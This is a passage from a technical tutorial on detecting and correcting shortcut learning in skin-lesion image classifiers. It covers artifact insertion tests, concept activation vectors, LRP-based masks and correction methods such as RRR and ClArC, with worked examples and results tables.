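Of every 100 lesions that are not melanomas, the VGG-16 labels 4 as melanoma in the original photographs and 88 when the photographs have a circle. With the circle, it can get at most 12 right, so at least half of the remaining 25% accuracy must come from actual melanomas, where the shortcut happens to give the correct label.

Adebayo and colleagues turn the test into a single number, the *spurious score*. For an artifact linked to class $j$, it is the probability that adding the artifact makes the model predict $j$, counting only images for which it did not already do so:

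$$SC_j = P\big(\hat{y}(T(x)) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. In the VGG-16 example, 96 of the 100 lesions could switch to melanoma. Between 84 and 88 of them did, depending on whether the original 4 errors stayed as they were, so the score for these lesions is about 0.88 to 0.92. Adebayo and colleagues count a model as reliant on an artifact above 0.85 and as free of it below 0.1. They chose these cutoffs to get clear cases for their experiments. A real artifact can easily land in between, and the team then has to weigh how harmful the extra errors are. A few more missed melanomas may justify a correction that a few more false alarms would not.

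Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter. When Pahde and colleagues pasted skin markers into test images, the accuracy of their VGG-16 fell by about 8 percentage points. Rulers lowered it by about 11 points, and band-aids lowered it by a similar amount. These drops are smaller than the one for the circle, but a band-aid pushes predictions toward ordinary moles, the largest class. A model that called every image with a band-aid a mole would still be right about all the moles, so it is more useful to count how many melanomas the model relabels as moles.

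A team can check whether errors come from covering part of the lesion by pasting a plain, skin-colored patch of the band-aid's size and shape in the same place. If the model calls a melanoma a mole with the band-aid but not with the plain patch, covering the lesion doesn't explain the error. The pattern of errors also helps, since hiding part of a lesion should cause various mistakes, while the shortcut should cause mostly one kind.

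The strength of the inserted artifact also matters. Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, controlled each artifact with a single variable and measured the accuracy of two skin-image networks across a range of values. This method is particularly useful for blur, color and lighting, which vary by degree. A team can use it to check whether the model fails at the levels that occur in its clinic or only at extreme ones.

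### Skin markings and a medical device

Researchers can also add an artifact physically. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network that was trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images (close-ups taken through a lit magnifier) and marketed in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) before and after marking the skin with violet surgical ink. They also cropped the marked photographs to show only the lesion.

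| Images | Melanomas detected | Moles correctly called benign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The network raised 17 false alarms on the unmarked moles and 58 on the same moles with ink beside them. This is strong evidence that the output depends on ink, because the lesions were the same and nobody had pasted anything into the photographs. The evidence on sensitivity is much weaker, because the increase from 95.7% to 100% comes from detecting one more melanoma.

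The AUC barely moved because it measures only ranking. Ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, so melanomas still mostly ranked above moles, but many moles crossed the alarm threshold. A reviewer who looked only at the AUC could have missed the problem.

Why the network learned this shortcut is less certain. The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common beside melanomas in the training images, but the test shows only how the trained network behaves.

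Later work by the same group suggests that general labels such as "ruler" are too broad for a test. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers, one at a time, to images of the same 130 lesions. Without a scale bar, the network, by then trained on more than 150,000 images, correctly called 87.9% of the moles benign. Four of the bars cut this to between 0% and 43.9%, where 0% means the network called every mole a melanoma. The other two caused no significant drop, so a team testing only one of those two would have concluded that scale bars were harmless.

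The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that the group found small and medium dark corners made little difference, while large ones significantly increased false alarms. The AUC again did not change.

### Removing the artifact

The opposite test starts from an image that contains the artifact and takes it out. The simplest method is to mask it, by covering its pixels with a neutral color or with nearby skin, and see how far the score falls. But covering any part of an image can change the score, because the patch itself is something the network has never seen. A fair test therefore needs random masks of the same size and shape, placed elsewhere in the same image. With $\Delta_A$ for the fall in score after covering the artifact and $\Delta_{M_i}$ for the fall after covering random area $i$, the effect to report is

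$$E(x) = \Delta_A(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_{M_i}(x)$$

Suppose covering a band-aid lowers the score for "mole" by 0.35. If random masks lower it by 0.05 on average, most of the effect comes from the band-aid, but if they lower it by 0.30, most of it comes from covering any part of the image. The random masks should not cover the lesion unless the artifact overlaps it.

Cropping has the same weakness. In the skin-marking study, the cropped images gave 3 false alarms and the unmarked ones gave 17, so cropping did more than remove ink. It also removed the surrounding skin and enlarged the lesion in the frame. The comparison of marked and unmarked skin is therefore better evidence about ink, although the cropping result may be useful for designing a remedy. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* takes a related approach, using segmentation to separate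 the lesion from its surroundings.

A removal test can also miss a shortcut. After a band-aid is removed, the model may give the same answer because the mole beside it still looks like a mole. The test can also fail when an image contains both a ruler and ink, since either may be enough to keep the score high.

Masks don't work for a color cast or a change in brightness, because there is no area to cover. For these, one can run the same test with a *counterfactual image*, in which the feature is changed and everything else stays the same. Dreyer and colleagues made simple ones by adding red to the test images. Generative models can make more elaborate ones, for example by replacing a pacemaker with plausible lung tissue. Pahde and colleagues cite Weng and colleagues, who use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to remove and create shortcuts.

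The generator may alter more than the artifact. If it also smooths the border of a lesion, the diagnosis may change for a valid reason. Subtracting the edited image from the original shows where the pixels differ, and a dermatologist can judge whether the lesion still looks the same.

### Can explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut?

Insertion and removal tests both require a suspected artifact. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations can help people find one when they don't know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding one of three artifacts to a single class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They compared these networks with normal ones, using the spurious score to confirm which networks relied on the artifact.

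They tested four heatmap methods and compared the resulting heatmaps using a visual similarity score, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The figures below are for hand X-rays with the tag.

- When the image contained the tag, heatmaps from the flawed network resembled an ideal heatmap of the tag alone, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81.
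- When the image had no tag, heatmaps from the flawed and sound networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such heatmaps would not alert anyone to the tag.
- When the image contained the tag, heatmaps from the sound network also resembled the ideal heatmap of the tag, at 0.46 to 0.61, although the network did not rely on it.

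The second result is somewhat disputable because the heatmaps did differ: a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak by their own rule. But an engineer normally has only one of the two networks and no sound version to compare it with. The third result matters most for confirming a finding. A heatmap that highlights a band-aid is a reason to run an insertion test, but the test is still needed to confirm the finding.

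Other kinds of explanation had the same limit. TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user supplies, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers named them. Its scores for ordinary clinical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal either artifact. Ranking the training images that most influenced a prediction exposed the tag only if someone had first picked a test image with a tag. Even people who knew about the blurred background found it hard to detect with heatmaps and TCAV.

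The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for the flawed classifier:

| What participants saw | Not told about artifacts | Told about possible artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
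| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, but only those who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the classifier. That result is modest, because the warning also lowered the median from 4 to 3 for the sound classifier with TCAV.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, but proposes a measure for directly comparing different kinds of explanation. This measure could show that explanations contain information about a shortcut, but the study with 200 people remains more relevant evidence on whether a person would notice it.

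Adebayo and colleagues did not test SpRAy, PCX or CRP. Part of the failure they describe comes from inspecting images that lack the artifact, which is less likely when a search covers a whole class. Their result for blur probably applies to these methods too, because a person still has to recognize what the images in a group share.

### Correct, keep or gather more evidence

In the table below, "keep" means leaving the model's use of the feature alone.

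| What the team knows | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is irrelevant, and inserting it shifts predictions toward the class it goes with | Correct | Save the poisoned test set and its results as a baseline |
| The feature is valid for one class and an artifact for another | Correct for the second class only | Check that the first class keeps its accuracy |
| The feature is valid but rare | Keep | Make sure the test set has enough such cases |
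| The feature is irrelevant, and several realistic versions of it leave predictions almost unchanged | Keep | Repeat the test whenever the model is retrained |
| A heatmap highlights the feature, but nobody has inserted or removed it | Gather more evidence | Run the insertion test |
| Inserting the feature changes predictions, but so does a plain patch | Gather more evidence | Insert it farther from the lesion |
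| The feature is valid in the lesion but not around it, like redness | Gather more evidence | Change the color of the lesion and the surrounding skin separately |
| Nobody can explain why the feature goes with the label | Gather more evidence | Compare image sources, and test on images from another hospital |

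## Labeling affected images and locating the artifact

To correct a model's use of rulers, a team needs to know which images contain one. The search has already found some of them, but it covers one class at a time, and rulers occur in every class. It also groups images by what the model relied on, so a photograph with a ruler can end up in another group if the lesion gave the model stronger evidence. A CAV helps the team find the remaining rulers among the 25,331 images and outline each one, which some corrections also require.

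### Fitting the CAV

To fit a CAV, Pahde and colleagues record a layer's activations for images with and without the artifact. As in the search, they keep only the largest value in each channel. Each image $x_i$ is then represented by a list of numbers $a(x_i)$ and has a label $t_i$, which is +1 if the image contains the artifact and −1 if it doesn't.

The usual way to get a direction from these lists is a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups. It chooses weights $h$ and a constant $b$ to minimize

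$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;1-t_i(h^{\top}a(x_i)+b)\big)+\lambda\|h\|_2$$

An image adds nothing to the sum if it lies on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin. Otherwise, it adds more the further it lies toward the wrong side. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. The resulting $h$ is the SVM version of the CAV.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) showed that these weights can separate the two groups very well and still point in the wrong direction. Suppose one channel responds to rulers and to bright skin, and another responds only to bright skin. Adding a ruler to an image raises only the first channel, so the true ruler direction is (1, 0). But the first channel also varies with skin brightness, which differs from patient to patient. A classifier can cancel this variation by subtracting the second channel from the first,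 which gives weights close to (1, −1). These weights detect rulers very well, but they point about 45 degrees away from the true ruler direction. Removing everything along (1, −1) would change a ruler's contribution from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Half of the ruler signal would remain, and the network would also register the skin as brighter than it is.

Differences in scale between channels cause a similar problem. If one channel's values were ten times larger, a ruler's effect on that channel would also be ten times larger. A classifier would need only a tenth of the weight there to make the same decisions, so its direction would point less along the channel the ruler affects most. Rescaling the channels beforehand helps, but people fitting CAVs often skip this step.

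The alternative is the *Pattern-CAV*. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, it asks how each channel changes with the label:

$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[a,t]}{\sigma_t^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2\, n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i)-\bar a\big)\big(t_i-\bar t\big)$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar t$ are the averages and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the labels. With labels of 1 and 0, this is simply a difference of means. If $n_+$ images contain the artifact and $n_-$ don't, the covariance is $\frac{n_+ n_-}{n^2}(\bar a_+ - \bar a_-)$ and the variance is $\frac{n_+ n_-}{n^2}$, so the fractions cancel:

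$$h^{\text{pat}} = \bar a_+ - \bar a_-$$

Labels of +1 and −1 halve the length of the Pattern-CAV but don't change its direction. In the ruler example, the Pattern-CAV is close to (1, 0) because the skin is about equally bright on average in both groups.

This argument requires the unrelated features to be independent of the artifact. If photographs with rulers tend to show brighter skin, the difference of means will include brightness. Band-aids are a more serious case because they occur only beside ordinary moles. Comparing images that have band-aids with the rest of ISIC 2019 would give a direction that mixes "band-aid" with "mole", so it makes sense to compare them only with images of moles without band-aids.

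Pahde and colleagues tested how closely the two versions matched the true direction. To find that direction, they inserted artifacts into skin images and hand X-rays, changed parts of computer-generated birds, and recorded how each image's activations changed. The Pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 on all three datasets, but the SVM was better at separating images with the artifact from those without it.

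The choice therefore depends on the task. The SVM cancels unrelated variation, which helps it detect affected images, but correcting the model requires knowing how the artifact changes the activations. In one comparison from the 2022 study, band-aids initially received 51% of the relevance in a VGG-16. Correcting the model with the SVM version reduced that share to 46%, while using the Pattern-CAV reduced it to 31%. The choice made little difference in ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, which depended less on band-aids before correction.

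### Scoring and labeling the images

A toy example with two channels and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) shows how the artifact score, $s = h^{\top}a(x)$, works:

- An image with activations (1, 2) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.
- An image with activations (1, 0) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6.

The image that scores 2.2 is more likely to contain the artifact, so a person should look at it first. The scores have no absolute meaning because they depend on the length of the CAV and on the layer, so scores from different layers can't be compared.

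Pahde and colleagues also describe a version that replaces activations with relevances for a chosen class. It ranks images by how much the artifact contributed to that class, which helps when a feature is valid for one class and an artifact for another. Activations are better for finding every image with a ruler, because they also detect rulers that did not affect the model's prediction.

The annotation loop turns these scores into labels:

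1. Label the images from the search as affected and all others as unaffected.
2. Fit a CAV to these labels.
3. Compute the artifact score of every image that currently counts as unaffected.
4. Have a person inspect a fixed number of the highest-scoring images and correct their labels.
5. Refit the CAV with the new labels, and repeat until the labels stop changing.

Refitting matters because the first labels mostly err by leaving affected images in the unaffected group. If the search found 40 images with rulers and the dataset contains several hundred, the first CAV is fitted to separate some ruler images from a group that also contains them. Each correction moves images into the correct group, so the next CAV is more accurate. The first CAV is also the least stable because an SVM's direction depends more on the value of $\lambda$ and on chance when there are few examples.

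In the published pseudocode, the person inspects only images that count as unaffected, so an image that the search wrongly included stays in the affected set. Checking the lowest-scoring images in that set would catch many of these errors. The labels can also stop changing before the loop has found every affected image. If the first examples all show black rulers, a group of transparent ones may rank too low for anyone to see. Checking a random sample from further down the list takes little effort, and any ruler images it turns up can go back into the loop.

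### How well the ranking works

Pahde and colleagues tested the ranking on images with known labels, using SVM-based CAVs. They compared each CAV with the single neuron in the same layer that performed best on separate validation images. They reported AUC and average precision, and the table gives average precision. To compute it, one goes down the ranked list, records what share of the images so far are affected each time an affected image appears, and averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1.

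| Network and layer | Band-aid: CAV / neuron | Ruler: CAV / neuron | Inserted circle: CAV / neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, tenth convolutional layer | 1.00 / 0.29 | 0.93 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.88 |
| ResNet50, third block | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.26 |
| Vision transformer, last layer | 0.96 / 0.08 | 0.88 / 0.24 | 0.83 / 0.50 |

For rulers in the ResNet50, the best result across blocks was 0.92 with a CAV and 0.70 with a single neuron. The gap was largest in the vision transformer, where a single neuron was almost useless for finding band-aids. For the circle in the VGG-16, however, one neuron did slightly better than the CAV.

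This difference is much smaller when measured by AUC. For rulers in the ResNet50's third block, AUC was 1.00 with the CAV and 0.99 with the neuron. But if 50 of 2,500 images contain a ruler, an AUC of 0.99 means that about 25 clean images rank above the average ruler image, and a person would have to look through all of them. Average precision reflects this extra work when the artifact is rare.

Some of the images counted as errors did contain the artifact or something similar. Among images without a ruler label, the team found rulers that earlier annotators had missed in images scoring at the 99th percentile. A high-scoring image without a skin marker label contained barely visible ink. In the dataset with inserted circles, high-scoring "clean" images had similar dark borders that occurred naturally. The true precision is therefore probably somewhat higher than the table suggests, but the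 team shows individual examples and does not count them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The experiment measures how well a CAV ranks images after training on existing labels. It doesn't show how many images a person must inspect when the loop starts from a few examples, which a team planning the work would want to know.

### Locating the artifact

To find where the ruler is, the team runs LRP from the artifact score instead of the diagnosis. The pass starts at the CAV's layer, with the relevances

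$$R(x) = a(x) \circ h$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two lists channel by channel. In the toy example, the image with activations (1, 2) starts with relevances (0.6, 1.6), which add up to its score of 2.2. LRP then passes these values backward to the pixels, and the heatmap shows which parts of the image made the score high. The same formula works for a single neuron, by setting its entry in $h$ to 1 and all the others to 0. If a CAV follows the 2023 convention and points away from the artifact, the team must flip its sign first, or the artifact will show up as negative relevance.

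The type of CAV probably matters here too. In the 2022 study, Pahde and colleagues made similar maps of the bird images by multiplying the CAV by the gradient. Maps from Pattern-CAVs highlighted the relevant part, such as the wing, while maps from classifier weights were noisy.

A heatmap can serve directly as a soft mask, in which brighter pixels count for more. For a mask with a sharp edge, the team applies Otsu's method, which tries every possible cutoff $\tau$ and keeps the one that maximizes

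$$w_0(\tau)\,w_1(\tau)\,\big(\mu_0(\tau)-\mu_1(\tau)\big)^2$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels below and above the cutoff, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average relevances. The formula favors a cutoff that splits the pixels into two groups with clearly different values. The method sets the cutoff automatically, but it finds one in almost any heatmap, including that of an image without a ruler, so the images must be labeled correctly before the masks can be accurate.

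Measuring the accuracy of a mask requires the true outline, which is available only for inserted artifacts. Pahde and colleagues used the overlap between the computed mask $M$ and the true mask $G$,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M\cap G|}{|M\cup G|}$$

which is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that don't touch. For the black circle on skin images, the overlap never exceeded 0.16. It was highest in the first block of the ResNet50 and fell to 0.04 in the last. The VGG-16 ranged from 0.14 down to 0.08. By contrast, the overlap reached 0.68 for timestamps on endoscopy images.

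In the first block of the ResNet50, 55% of the relevance fell within the true mask. The overlap scores are still low because the networks responded only to the border of the circle, while the true mask covers the whole black area. Suppose that area has 10,000 pixels, and the computed mask has 2,000, of which 1,600 lie inside the area. The overlap is then 1,600 / 10,400, or about 0.15, even though 80% of the computed mask is correct.

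Whether this is a problem depends on what the mask is for. To cut out the circle and paste it into test images, you need a mask that covers all of it. A correction that penalizes attention to the artifact may need only the part the model uses. This fits the results for the VGG-16, where correction worked as well with computed masks as with true ones, although the ResNet50 did better with true masks.

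This check is not possible for real artifacts because there are no true outlines to compare the masks with. The published masks for band-aids and rulers look plausible, but Pahde and colleagues caution that evaluation with estimated masks is prone to error. A reviewer should ask to see a random selection of cutouts. If many contain part of a lesion, pasting them into test images will add false evidence along with the artifact.

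### When labels or masks go wrong

An unsuitable layer can ruin both steps. Early layers mostly represent simple features such as color and edges, while objects such as band-aids are represented closer to the output. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, average precision in a VGG-16 was 0.16 in the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 in the tenth. There may be no layer where a straight boundary cleanly separates images with the artifact from those without it. The best layer for finding images can also differ from the best one for drawing masks, so a team should choose them separately. A small set of carefully labeled images is enough to compare layers for retrieval, and a team can compare them for localization by inserting an artifact.

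Concepts can also be entangled, meaning that their directions overlap. Pahde and colleagues give the example of color patterns that indicate a lesion, which a network may represent similarly to natural variation in skin tone. A CAV for skin tone would then also give high scores to some lesions. Warning signs include a ranked list whose top images share something besides the artifact, and a heatmap for a ruler that also highlights the lesion. Adding examples that break the link, such as rulers beside many different kinds of lesion, may help. Sparse autoencoders could also provide cleaner directions, but the team leaves that to future work.

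Diffuse artifacts, such as a color cast, have no outline to find, but the affected images can still be labeled very accurately. For brightened chest X-rays, average precision with a CAV was at least 0.97 in every network and layer tested. A team facing such an artifact can use the annotation loop as usual, skip the masks, and choose a correction that needs only the CAV.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and update each patch using information from all the others, a step called attention. As the table above shows, a CAV can still find affected images in these networks. Drawing masks is harder because the standard LRP rules don't suit attention. In the 2025 study, Pahde and colleagues saw no reliable way to pass relevance backward through a vision transformer, so they divided each image into superpixels, which are regions of similar color. They then applied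 SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of regions to estimate how much each one contributes to the artifact score. The mask includes or leaves out whole regions, so it can't separate a ruler from skin when both fall in the same region.

Researchers at the same institute had already proposed LRP rules for attention. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, dealt with three operations that cause trouble:

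- *Softmax* turns raw attention values $x_i$ into weights $s_i$ that add up to 1. If $R'_i$ is the relevance arriving at each weight, the raw value receives $R_i = x_i\big(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\big)$.
- *Matrix products* multiply two quantities that both depend on the image. Each one receives half of the relevance of their product.
- *Normalization layers* rescale the activations. A simple linear approximation can lose about 99% of the relevance here, so the new rule passes it through unchanged.

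They also use a rule to reduce noise, which is much stronger in vision transformers than in language models. A single backward pass computes relevance for both pixels and internal units. The team already starts such passes from single neurons in a language model. Since a CAV is a weighted combination of neurons, a pass could in principle start from a CAV too, and AttnLRP could replace the superpixels, at least in ViT-B/16, the plain vision transformer used in the 2025 study.

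There is little evidence on how precise the resulting masks would be. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on 1,000 everyday photographs. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object 83% of the time, compared with 61% for a random point and 93% for Grad-CAM, an older and simpler method. This test is lenient because the boxes are large and usually central, and because it ignores the rest of the heatmap. On a stricter measure, the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, no method exceeded 0.60, but that comparison did not include AttnLRP. Rulers are likely to be harder to locate than these objects because they are thin and often lie at the edge of the image.

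Many newer transformers restrict attention to small windows or merge patches, and AttnLRP has no published rules for these steps. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found in *HiLRP* that applying AttnLRP to these models anyway can shrink the total relevance to zero or inflate it several times over, while the heatmaps still look well placed. A mask might still be usable, because it depends only on which pixels are brighter than others. But the artifact relevance would be unreliable, because it is a share of the prediction and the parts may not add up to the whole. HiLRP avoids the problem by breaking these networks into four basic types of operation, each with a rule that preserves the total.

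Even in plain transformers, LRP may lose some relevance. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore the positional encoding, which represents where each patch belongs. This could matter for an artifact that always appears in the same place, such as the black circle. Before replacing superpixels with any of these methods, a team can insert an artifact with a known outline and check whether the new mask overlaps it better and whether the pixel scores still add up to the artifact score.

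## Choosing and applying a correction

Once the team has labels, masks and a CAV, it can correct the model. The main methods differ in what they change and what they need.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning or rebalancing | The training images | A label for each image | Usually from scratch |
| RRR (right for the right reasons) | The training loss | Masks | Fine-tuning |
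| CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalization) | The training loss | Masks | Fine-tuning |
| Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) | The training loss | A CAV | Fine-tuning |
| Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC) | Activations during fine-tuning | A CAV | Fine-tuning |
| Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) | Activations at prediction time | A CAV | None |
| Reactive P-ClArC | Activations of selected images at prediction time | A CAV and a rule for selecting images | None |

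A CAV is cheaper to get than a set of masks, because fitting one takes only a yes-or-no label per image.

### Changing the data

The most direct remedy is to delete the affected images and retrain. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) tested this in *S²COPE* on the colored patches that appear beside benign lesions in ISIC images. They trained a vision-language model to describe images in short phrases, rewarding phrases that fit one image better than the others. On skin images, the model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker". They then picked the ten clusters of phrases that best matched images known to have patches, deleted the 6,463 training images that these clusters flagged, and retrained a linear classifier.

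The effect was measured by inserting a patch into each malignant test image that the classifier got right. The patch caused an error in 74.9% of these images before the cleaning and 59.9% after it.

That is a real improvement, but the classifier still fails on most of the images. One likely reason is that the filter missed some patches. Of the images it deleted, 95.5% contained a patch, but it found only 83.4% of all the images with patches. By these figures, roughly 1,200 images with patches stayed in the training set, all of them benign, so the classifier could still learn the shortcut. The team also chose the clusters using existing patch labels, which wouldn't be available for an unknown artifact.

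Rebalancing keeps all the images and repeats the rare combinations of label and artifact until the two are no longer correlated. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared rebalancing with methods that split a network's internal representation into one part for the diagnosis and another for the confounding feature, and penalize statistical dependence between them. Combining the two approaches worked better than rebalancing alone.

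Rebalancing could help with rulers, which occur in every class of ISIC 2019, but not with band-aids, because the dataset has no images of melanoma with a band-aid to repeat. Two popular methods from research on robust training also can't use a combination of label and artifact that is missing from the data. Group DRO trains the model to do well on whichever combination it handles worst, and deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits the last layer on a small balanced set.

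Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) avoids this problem by generating the missing images. It alters training images just enough to flip the model's decision, then adds the altered images to the training set. Delzer and Bender compared CFKD, RR-ClArC, P-ClArC, Group DRO and DFR on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. CFKD improved the models most consistently, and the methods based on explanations generally did better than Group DRO and DFR. CFKD was the only one of the five that did not need artifact labels, but it depends on an image generator that changes the right feature.

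### Penalizing sensitivity to masked pixels

Penalty methods continue training the existing model with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}}$$

The first term rewards correct diagnoses, the second grows with the model's use of the artifact, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For RRR, the penalty is

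$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRR}} = \big\| \nabla_x \log f(x) \circ m \big\|_2^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \log f(x)$ gives, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. The mask $m$ is 1 on the artifact and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying by it keeps only the gradients at the artifact's pixels. Suppose an image has three pixels with gradients 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and a ruler covers the first two. The penalty is $0.5^2 + (-0.2)^2 = 0.29$. The third pixel adds nothing, so the model can depend on it without being penalized.

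In 2023, Pahde and colleagues used a variant of the penalty that divides by the overall size of the gradient. Training then can't reduce the penalty by making the model less sensitive to every pixel, so it has to move sensitivity away from the ruler.

CDEP, which Rieger and colleagues proposed, replaces gradients with importance scores from the forward pass. It splits the computation into a contribution $\beta_M$ from the masked pixels and a contribution $\beta_R$ from the rest, and penalizes

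$$\frac{e^{\beta_M}}{e^{\beta_M}+e^{\beta_R}}$$

The penalty is about 0.88 if the ruler contributes 2 and the rest of the image 0, and 0.5 if both contribute equally. CDEP needs a separate implementation for each type of network, and in 2023 the existing ones did not work with EfficientNets.

Both methods depend on masks, so neither suits an artifact that covers the whole image. A mask for a color cast would include the lesion, and the penalty would then discourage the model from using the lesion too.

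### Correcting along the CAV

RR-ClArC applies the same idea inside the network. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety* (2024), defined the penalty as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR-ClArC}} = \big( \nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h \big)^2$$

where $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the CAV's layer. The gradient gives the effect of each channel on the output, and its product with the CAV $h$ gives the effect of adding a little more of the artifact. The penalty is zero when adding or removing the artifact makes no difference.

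In the toy example with two channels and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), if the melanoma score rises by 2 for each unit of the first channel and by 1 for each unit of the second, the product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the penalty is 4. With effects of 4 and −3, the product is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so the penalty is also 0. The model still uses both channels, and more strongly than before, but in a combination that the ruler doesn't change.

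A team can apply the penalty to one class only. Dreyer and colleagues inserted timestamps into photographs of tench, a fish, and corrected the model for that class. Classes such as digital clocks, for which something like a timestamp is valid evidence, kept their accuracy. RRR can also target one class.

To correct all classes at once, the team gave each class's score a random plus or minus sign for every image, then applied the penalty to the sum. This worked better than simply adding the scores, which can hide the shortcut. For example, if a ruler raises the melanoma score by 2 and lowers the mole score by 2, the total doesn't change and the penalty is zero.

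P-ClArC leaves the weights alone and edits the activations each time the model makes a prediction. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, write it as

$$a'(x) = a(x) - h h^{\top}\big(a(x) - \bar a_-\big)$$

where $h$ has length 1 and $\bar a_-$ is the average activation of images without the artifact. The formula moves each image along the CAV until its artifact score equals the clean average, and leaves everything at right angles to the CAV unchanged.

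In the toy example, the image with activations (1, 2) has an artifact score of 2.2. If clean images average 0.6, the correction has to lower the score by 1.6, so it subtracts 1.6 times the CAV:

$$(1,\,2) - 1.6 \times (0.6,\,0.8) = (0.04,\,0.72)$$

The new score is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.6, as intended. The rest of the network then processes the image as if it contained as much ruler as the average clean image.

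Delzer and Bender explain why this can work without training. If the artifact occurs in only one class, as band-aids do, a model with the shortcut and a model without it can make the same predictions on all clean images, so moving every image to the clean side is enough. If the artifact occurs in several classes, the two models' predictions may differ on clean images too, and the network may need fine-tuning after the projection.

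A-ClArC works in the opposite direction, raising every image's artifact score during fine-tuning to the average for the affected images. If that average is 2.2, the clean image (1, 0) becomes (1.96, 1.28). Since every image then seems to contain a ruler, the ruler no longer helps to predict the class, and training shifts the model toward other features.

Errors in the CAV carry over into all of these methods, so a Pattern-CAV is the better choice here. Fitting it to pairs made by pasting the artifact into clean images can improve it further. For reflections on skin images, Bareeva and colleagues measured how well the CAV matched the real change in activations, where 1 is a perfect match. A Pattern-CAV fitted to pasted pairs scored 0.62, while one fitted to ordinary photographs with and without reflections scored 0.47.

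*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also automates the labeling used to find the direction. For chest X-rays in which a drain indicates a collapsed lung, a language model scored 120 components of a sparse autoencoder by how likely each was to be spurious. The highest-scoring components supplied both the image labels and the direction to correct, so the method needed no drain labels. However, if the language model scores a valid sign as spurious, the correction will suppress that sign.

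### Results on the black circle

In 2025, Pahde and colleagues compared the methods on the networks they had trained with the black circle inserted into melanoma images. Each table cell gives accuracy first on the original test images, then on the poisoned test set, where every image has a circle.

| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.81 / 0.27 |
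| RRR, true masks | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.59 |
| RRR, computed masks with a sharp edge | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.87 / 0.43 | – |
| RRR, heatmaps as soft masks | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.87 / 0.44 | – |
| RR-ClArC | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.31 |
| P-ClArC | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.30 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.84 / 0.59 | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.30 |

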